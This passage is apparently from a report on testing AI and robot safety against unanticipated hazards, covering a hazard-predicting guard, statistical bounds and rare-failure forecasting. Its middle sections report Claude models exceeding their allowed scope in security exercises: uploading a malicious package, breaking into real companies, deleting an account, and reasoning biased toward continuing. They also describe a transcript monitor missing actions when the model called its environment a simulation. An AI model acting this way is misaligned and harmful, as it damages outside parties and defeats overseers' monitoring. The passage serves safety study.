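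The guard is a vision-language model that predicts the consequence of a proposed action and blocks the action if that consequence is hazardous. Liu and colleagues trained it on 80% of their 143 scenario templates. With the guard running, the policies triggered 6% to 11% of the traps built from the other 20%. But the team generated all 143 templates from one hand-written inventory of actions and spatial relations, so the held-out templates contain only kinds of hazard that the team had thought of.

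For a more independent test, they had GPT-5 write new hazards:

1. GPT-5 received an ordinary task, the available objects and their properties, and the safe layout. It did not receive the team's hazard categories, inventory or placement rules, or the guard's training data or outputs.
2. The team recorded the proposals and compared them with the existing inventory and training scenarios.
3. The team checked, among other things, that the ordinary action would trigger each hazard, that the hazard disappeared in a control layout, and that the robot had a safe way to finish the task.
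4. The team froze the remaining tasks before testing the guard on them.

Only two hazards remained. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens it. In the other, an object stands in the path of a door the robot is pushing. The table gives percentages from 40 trials for each policy and condition.

| Policy | Hazard triggered, no guard | Hazard triggered, guard | Safe task completed, no guard | Safe task completed, guard |
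|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 90.0 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| π0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| RT-2 | 82.5 | 30.0 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| All three | 84.2 | 24.2 | 63.3 | 55.8 |

The guard prevented most of the accidents, so what it learned applies beyond its training scenes. But it did worse here than on the held-out templates, where the same three policies triggered an average of 8.6% of traps with the guard. Without it, their rates were about 84% to 85% in both tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the policies needed extra training to do the new tasks at all, but it suggests that testing on templates held out from the team's own list overstated how well the guard would work on other hazards.

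Two hazards are too few to say how much better. The guard let through 29 accidents in 120 trials, with 60 trials for each hazard. Liu and colleagues report these accidents by policy, not by hazard, so the guard may have done about equally well on both, or it may have stopped every door collision and missed almost half of the drawer accidents. They acknowledge that the door hazard repeats a mechanism from their own categories, in which an opening microwave door knocks over a nearby object. Only the drawer gap could therefore be a new kind of hazard, and it arguably resembles their category of objects that lose their support.

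### Whether a model shares the developers' blind spots

Hiding the categories from GPT-5 prevents copying, but it can still come up with the same ones. GPT-5 learned about household accidents largely from human writing, as presumably did the model underlying the guard, so both could miss a danger that people rarely describe. The previous section raised a similar concern about Claude models that designed safety methods, approved them and audited the results.

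Liu and colleagues also limited what GPT-5 could contribute. They chose the tasks and objects, asked for hazards that depend on layout, and kept only those that worked in their simulator. They would probably have rejected a proposal about fumes from mixed cleaning products.

A method that ecologists developed for counting animals can estimate how many hazards all the authors missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one author lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second author found 12 of the first author's 20, or 60%. If the second author found the same share of all hazards, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing. The calculation assumes that the authors work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to think of. If both authors tend to think of the same hazards, their lists overlap more and the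 estimate of missing hazards is too low.

Liu and colleagues recorded GPT-5's proposals but describe only the two they kept, so their results don't support such an estimate. Authors with different experience, such as paediatric nurses or accident investigators, might repeat fewer of the developers' hazards than another language model does.

### Four incidents during security tests

Real incidents can reveal situations that every author overlooked, because nobody has to imagine them in advance. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

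- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the internet and broke into a system unrelated to the exercise. It stopped when it recognised that the system was real.
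- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into another organisation's machine.

Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had found milder forms of both in earlier tests. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But nothing in its pre-release audits suggested behaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested the situation that made the failure serious, a security exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

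Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly in environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests. This was the only warning sign in the tests, and it was weak, because the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the version without the training more usable, so Anthropic chose it. It now considers that choice a mistake, because later experiments linked such training to less biased reasoning.

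### Incidents that nobody finds

Incidents can serve as tests only if someone discovers them. According to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, some of the breaches dated from April 2026 but came to light only in July. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

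Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agents doing the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

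Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the wider search works, but it doesn't show how well the search finds unfamiliar kinds of incident. In another Anthropic experiment, a monitor that reads transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. Known incidents therefore probably over-represent the kinds that existing monitors recognise.

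### Testing a fix on later incidents

An incident is a held-out test of a fix if the developers froze the fix before anyone on the team knew of the incident, even if the incident happened before the freeze. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but a fix frozen in June could not have been designed around it because the team had not yet discovered it. Testers can rebuild the situation and run the system with and without the fix. They should set a rule in advance for which incidents to include, so that nobody can leave out those that the fix handles badly.

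Anthropic's tests of newer models come close to this design. Opus 5 already existed when the first three incidents came to light in July 2026, and Anthropic says it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed those incidents. It replayed each of the three transcripts to just before the harmful action and let a newer model choose the next step. The table shows the approximate percentage of replays in which each model did not proceed.

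| Transcript | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23 | 100 | 85 |
| Internal research model | Near 0 | Near 0 | 75 |
| Opus 4.7 | 17 | 48 | 82 |

On the second transcript, Opus 5 did no better than the model from the incident, but a developer with only the first would have concluded that it had solved the problem. Three incidents are as weak a basis for a general estimate as three held-out tasks. Anthropic also cautions that the newer models took only a single step, continuing from another model's actions.

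Anthropic also tested safeguards that it had not built for this kind of failure. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which look for attempts to misuse the model for hacking, would have blocked all three incidents near the start. They would have done so because the instructions describe an attack exercise, so they would also have blocked a properly isolated exercise. A different classifier, which checks the actions of Claude's coding agent, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

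Rebuilding an incident can also change the situation the test is meant to reproduce. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Whenever the two newer models did so, their reasoning described the environment as simulated. They were right, but the environment in the Mythos 5 incident was real. The test therefore can't show how often the newer models would do the same on the real internet.

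Anthropic has since made scenarios based on the incidents a standard part of its testing before release. A developer should check that a known failure doesn't recur. But once the scores influence which version of a model the company releases, the scenarios are validation tasks, and if developers train on similar ones, a good result shows only that the model has learned to handle a known failure. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers to study, so it may end up in the pre-training data of future models. A clean test of those models will need incidents that come to light later.

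### What zero failures can show

Independent authors and incidents usually supply only a few scenarios. Suppose testers draw 20 scenarios at random from a population and run a system 50 times in each, without a single failure. Let q be the share of scenarios in the population in which the system always fails. The probability that 20 random scenarios include none of these is (1 − q)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

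(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The system could therefore fail in up to 14% of scenarios. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent, the pooling mistake described in the first section, would give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.3%. Testers would need 299 scenarios without a failure to lower the bound to 1%.

The repeated runs do help find scenarios in which the system fails only occasionally. If the system fails with probability f on each run of such a scenario, all 50 runs succeed with probability (1 − f)⁵⁰. The bound on the share of such scenarios then becomes 0.139 / [1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰].

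| Failure rate in an affected scenario | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Upper bound on the share of affected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 61% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 95% | No useful limit |

By the same calculation, even if EnvTrap's guard had stopped every accident in both of GPT-5's hazards, it could still have failed on up to 78% of hazards from the same source. That figure assumes the two hazards were drawn at random, but Liu and colleagues selected them.

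### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

If testers have seen some failures, they can use them to estimate how often a new kind will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all observations)

Suppose a company has logged 200 robot accidents and sorted them into 30 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next accident is of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%, because 12 of the 200 logged accidents would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199.

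The estimate depends on how people define the kinds. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven test runs, because four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. If each incident counts as a kind, three kinds occurred once, and the estimate is 3/7, or 43%. If all seven runs count as one kind, an attack on a system outside the exercise, no kind occurred only once and the estimate is zero. Seven runs, four of them nearly identical, are far too few for either figure to be reliable, but definitions can also change the result for a longer log. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so a 6% chance of a new kind of accident could refer to scratched furniture or to a fire.

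Both the zero-failure bound and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future situations are independent draws from the population that the testers sampled. If the company's robots worked only in offices, its 200 accidents don't show how often new kinds will occur in homes with small children. Data on more office accidents would make the estimate more precise, but it would still apply only to offices.

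### Unknown hazardous scenarios in driving

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has malfunctioned. For example, an automatic braking system may work as designed but fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. The most difficult category is hazardous scenarios that developers do not know about.

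Developers look for these scenarios through analysis, varied simulations and road tests. When they find one, it becomes a known hazardous scenario, and they can fix the hazard and test for it. They can't show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, so the standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable and for monitoring after the vehicle is on sale.

Road testing alone can seldom provide this evidence for rare accidents. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its makers would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Those miles would also have to represent the roads, weather and traffic that customers will meet.

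### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model can answer more questions in a day than testers could ask in years. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures at that scale from a much smaller test. They estimate the probability p that a query produces a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it does so once. A query with p = 0.0001 will usually look safe, but p still indicates how close the model is to failing.

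They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise with the number of queries, and that its logarithm shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. If this continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

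In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Deployed models receive far more queries, so a forecast for real use would have to extend the trend well beyond the range they tested.

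The method needs an accurate p for each query, which takes many samples when p is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

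To avoid taking so many samples, they alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe version and correct for the difference:

estimated p = average over samples of [ (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × P(answer, original model) / P(answer, unsafe version) ]

If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 1,000 and the original gives it with probability 1 in 1,000,000, each such answer counts as 0.001. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful answers with that weight, the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0002. On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It can still underestimate the risk if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. It also requires access to the model's weights, whereas *Quantifying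 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models whose weights testers can't access.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, an ordinary paraphrase raised that probability from about one in a million to 19% for the model Phi-4. A low estimate for one wording is therefore little evidence that the risk is low when another user words the question differently.

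They then estimated the risk for 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases and used the results to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, and the split was random. Nearly every question must have had paraphrases in both parts, so the test covered new wordings of familiar questions and could not show whether the predictions would hold for new questions.

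Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and warn that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications. Both methods need a rule or a judge model to detect the harmful behaviour. They can estimate how often a known kind of harm will occur in untested queries, but they can't count a kind of harm that nobody has specified. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with queries from actual use. This would reduce the mismatch between test and deployment, but the forecasts would still depend on the rule or judge.
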